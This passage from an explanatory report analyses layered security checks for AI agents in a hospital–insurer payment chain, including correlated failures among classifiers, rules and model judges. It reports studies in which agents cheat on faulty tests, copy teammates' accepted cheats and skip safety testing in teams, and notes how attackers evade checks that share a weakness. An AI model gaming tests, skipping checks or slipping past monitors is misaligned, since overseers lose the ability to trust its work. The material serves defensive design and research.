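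| A hijacked agent stays within its authority | No help | No help | Stops some attacks | Shows what the agent did, but rarely why |
| A server alters data between two agents | Stops it, if the sender signs the request | Catches amounts above the limit and wrong beneficiaries | Catches implausible values | Message hashes reveal it |
| Someone deletes a record | No help | No help | No help | Reveals the gap, if another party kept a copy or a hash |

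Most of these controls cover different failures, so one doesn't catch what another misses. Suppose 100 attacks reach the insurer, 50 from impostors and 50 from a hijacked hospital agent. Authentication stops 49 of the impostors, content validation stops 40 of the hijacked agent's claims, and neither stops any attacks of the other kind, so 11 succeed. Perfect authentication would only reduce that to 10, while a content check that stopped 45 hijacked claims would reduce it to 6.

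### Three checks against the same attack

Layers back one another up when each could stop the same attack. For example, a hijacked agent's claim might have to pass a classifier, a second model and a check against a price list. The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

Take 1,000 attacks and three checks that each miss 10% of them.

1. The first check misses 100 attacks.
2. If the checks fail independently, the second misses 10 of those 100.
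3. The third misses one of those 10, so the joint miss rate is 0.1%.

Now suppose a fifth of each check's misses have one shared cause. For example, all three checks might use the same software to extract text from PDFs, and it garbles certain files.

1. The shared cause accounts for 20 of each check's 100 misses. These 20 attacks get past all three checks.
2. Each check misses another 80 attacks, or 8%, for reasons of its own. The chance that all three do so for the same attack is 0.08<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.05%.
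3. The joint miss rate is 2% + 0.05% = 2.05%, about 20 times the rate for independent checks.

In general, if *n* checks each miss a share *p* of attacks and a share *β* of those misses has a common cause, the joint miss rate is about

*P* = *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)*<sup>n</sup>*

Reliability engineers call *β* the beta factor (Yang, 2026, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*). The first term doesn't depend on *n*, so adding a fourth check with the same weakness would leave the joint miss rate at about 2%. Halving the shared part to a tenth instead would nearly halve the rate, to 1.07%.

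The effect of a longer chain depends on the attack. If an attacker can try something new at each of five hops and needs only one success, the chance of success is

1 − (1 − *P*)<sup>5</sup>

This raises 0.1% to 0.5%, and 2.05% to about 9.8%. If a single message has to get past the checks at every hop, the chance is *P*<sup>5</sup>, which is under four in a billion even with the shared cause. In that case more hops help the insurer, but only if the hops fail independently. If all five use the same PDF software, the chance stays close to 2%.

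### Separately written programs fail together

Engineers of safety-critical systems once hoped to make versions of a program independent by having separate teams write them. They ran the versions side by side and compared the results, as in the flap controls of the Airbus A310.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment, and the programs then ran on a million random test cases. Twenty-three were right more than 99.9% of the time, but at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent.

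Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand. For example, the programs had to recognise when three points lie on a straight line, and more than one programmer handled an angle of zero degrees between the points but forgot 180 degrees. Programmers from different universities still made the same mistakes because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. They counted 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently, and traced many of them to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Even so, taking the majority output of three programs reduced the average number of failures per million cases from 387 to 131.

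### Language models share mistakes too

An insurer might have one company's language model review decisions made by another's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared more than 350 models, suggests that this protects less than it seems to. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. So replacing both models with better ones reduces the number of mistakes but may make the two models more likely to share those that remain.

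A larger panel doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have been expected to fail together on fewer than one. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes that a panel of *k* judges is worth as

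*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

where *φ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6. People often disagreed about these items as well, but by Kohli's estimate the difficulty of the items explains only a small part of the shortfall.

*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for product data, where 21 combinations of models and prompts were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so switching model families helps more than rewriting the prompt.

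Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that the overlap between each pair of models' failures isn't enough, in general, to calculate how often all the models fail together. Two groups of models can have identical pairwise correlations and different joint failure rates. In Chen's data, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, but a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The insurer therefore has to test its checks together.

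### A rule and a model overlap less than two models

Yang did this for checks on agents' actions, such as a command to delete a database. The test set contained 560 actions that a good check should block. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that looked for patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models that judged the action.

| Layers | Misses of each layer alone | Joint misses predicted by multiplying | Joint misses observed |
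|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and one model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two models | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The result for two models corresponds to a beta factor of nearly one half in the formula above, well over the one fifth in the invented example. Using a model from another company made little difference.

Improving one layer didn't always improve the whole defence. Yang added rules for cloud systems, which cut the number of attacks the rule layer missed by a fifth. But when the rules were combined with three models, the new rules stopped no additional attacks, because the models already caught the same ones.

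The result for rules and models is encouraging but limited. Yang found no correlation between them, but that doesn't prove they are independent. The original rules missed 53% of cloud-related actions, which they weren't written to cover, and a layer that misses half of all attacks adds little even if it is independent. On another team's collection of dangerous commands, every layer missed most cases, and the rules and models overlapped more. The tests also didn't include attackers who adapted to the checks. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches, leaving only the model to catch it.

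### Agents may check less when others are present

Each layer discussed so far is a fixed check that works the same way with or without the others. But two studies from November 2026 found that AI agents may behave differently in a group.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of a manager and eight coders, all using the same model. Each had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below USD 1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers typically ran each set-up about 30 times.

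With three of the five models, the teams' programs caught far fewer sepsis cases. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6. With the other two models it was at most five points. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points, so a good result on one task does not guarantee a good result on another.

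Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice missed patients, or to fix the problem when they did notice. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviours, the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead (one coder who was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it).

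All the models were from Anthropic's Claude family and nobody was attacking the teams, but the same thing could happen in the reimbursement chain. The hospital agent might skip a check because the insurer will look at the claim anyway, and the insurance agent might rely on the hospital to have done it already. This is another reason for the payment system to compare every payment with the user's limit, no matter who else has checked.

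### A rejected cheat can still spread

In the other study, one agent's failure made the next agent more likely to fail. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one test had a wrong expected answer, so a correct program would always fail it. They were instructed to report such a problem and forbidden to write code that targeted the test.

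When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, but 94% did when they could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. If two agents with a 7% failure rate were independent, both would cheat about 0.5% of the time. If the second sees the first one's accepted cheat, both would cheat about 6.6% of the time (94% of 7%).

Catching cheats didn't stop other agents from cheating. Vaid had an AI reviewer read each submission, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. The cheats appeared in a shared record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw one there then cheated too. One likely reason is that the record showed them code that passed the test. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

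Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. Models also differ a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

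If the insurer's agent rejects an inflated claim but leaves it in a memory that other agents read, those agents may learn from it how to inflate claims. The rejected text belongs in an audit log that investigators can read and working agents can't. Vaid hasn't tested whether removing rejected cheats stops cheating from spreading, but this precaution takes little effort.

### Choose layers that differ in kind

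The evidence favours combining checks that fail for different reasons. For a payment, the insurer could use a signature, a fixed rule and a model:

| Layer | What it checks | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Who authorised the payment, and whether anyone changed the authorisation | A stolen key or a broken algorithm |
| Fixed rule | Whether the amount and beneficiary are within the user's limits | A case the rule's author didn't think of |
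| Model | Whether the doctor's letter supports the treatment | Persuasive or misleading text |

These layers can still share a weakness. If the rule takes its limit from a field that the hospital agent can rewrite, EUR 9000 may pass both the signature check and the rule, as happened when Donno and colleagues gave their hospital agent the shared key. The layers also share a weakness if one administrator account can change the keys, the rules and the model's instructions. The same is true if a single gateway runs every check, because one break-in could disable them all.

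To choose another layer, the insurer can run the same attacks through all its checks and count the ones that get past them all. Yang did this with four groups of three models, counting a referral to a human as a miss. Across the four groups, the fixed rules caught a total of 86 cases that all three models had missed, and a fourth model caught 22.

If all *n* representative attacks in such a test fail, the insurer can be 95% confident only that the joint miss rate is below about 3/*n*. Supporting a claim of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 attacks without a single success, and even that gives little evidence about new kinds of attack. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, similarly concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can show that separately written versions fail independently at the extremely low failure rates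 life-critical software needs.

### When another layer makes things worse

Adding layers also adds parts that can break. Knight and Leveson point out that redundancy can therefore lower a system's reliability, even in hardware. Sagan, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), makes a related argument about adding guards at nuclear facilities. The guards may share a weakness, each may rely on the others to stay alert, or managers may take more risks because they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of a security system with a growing number of guards, in *How a System Backfires* (2008), supported two of these three mechanisms.

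In Srinivasan and colleagues' teams, agents rely on one another. The third mechanism could also affect the insurer through its managers, who might let the software pay larger claims without involving a clerk once they have added a model that reviews claims. If that model and the existing checks miss the same attacks, the insurer would lose more money than before.

Extra layers also refuse more honest claims. If three independent checks each wrongly refuse 2% of them, together they refuse 1 − 0.98<sup>3</sup>, or about 5.9%. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that seven stacked safeguards let through more attacks than tests of the individual layers predicted, and refused more harmless requests.

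A new layer can also give an attacker another way in. If the model that reviews doctors' letters holds a token for the payment system, an attacker who hijacks it can pay out EUR 9000. If the model has no tools or credentials, the attacker can only make it give a wrong answer.
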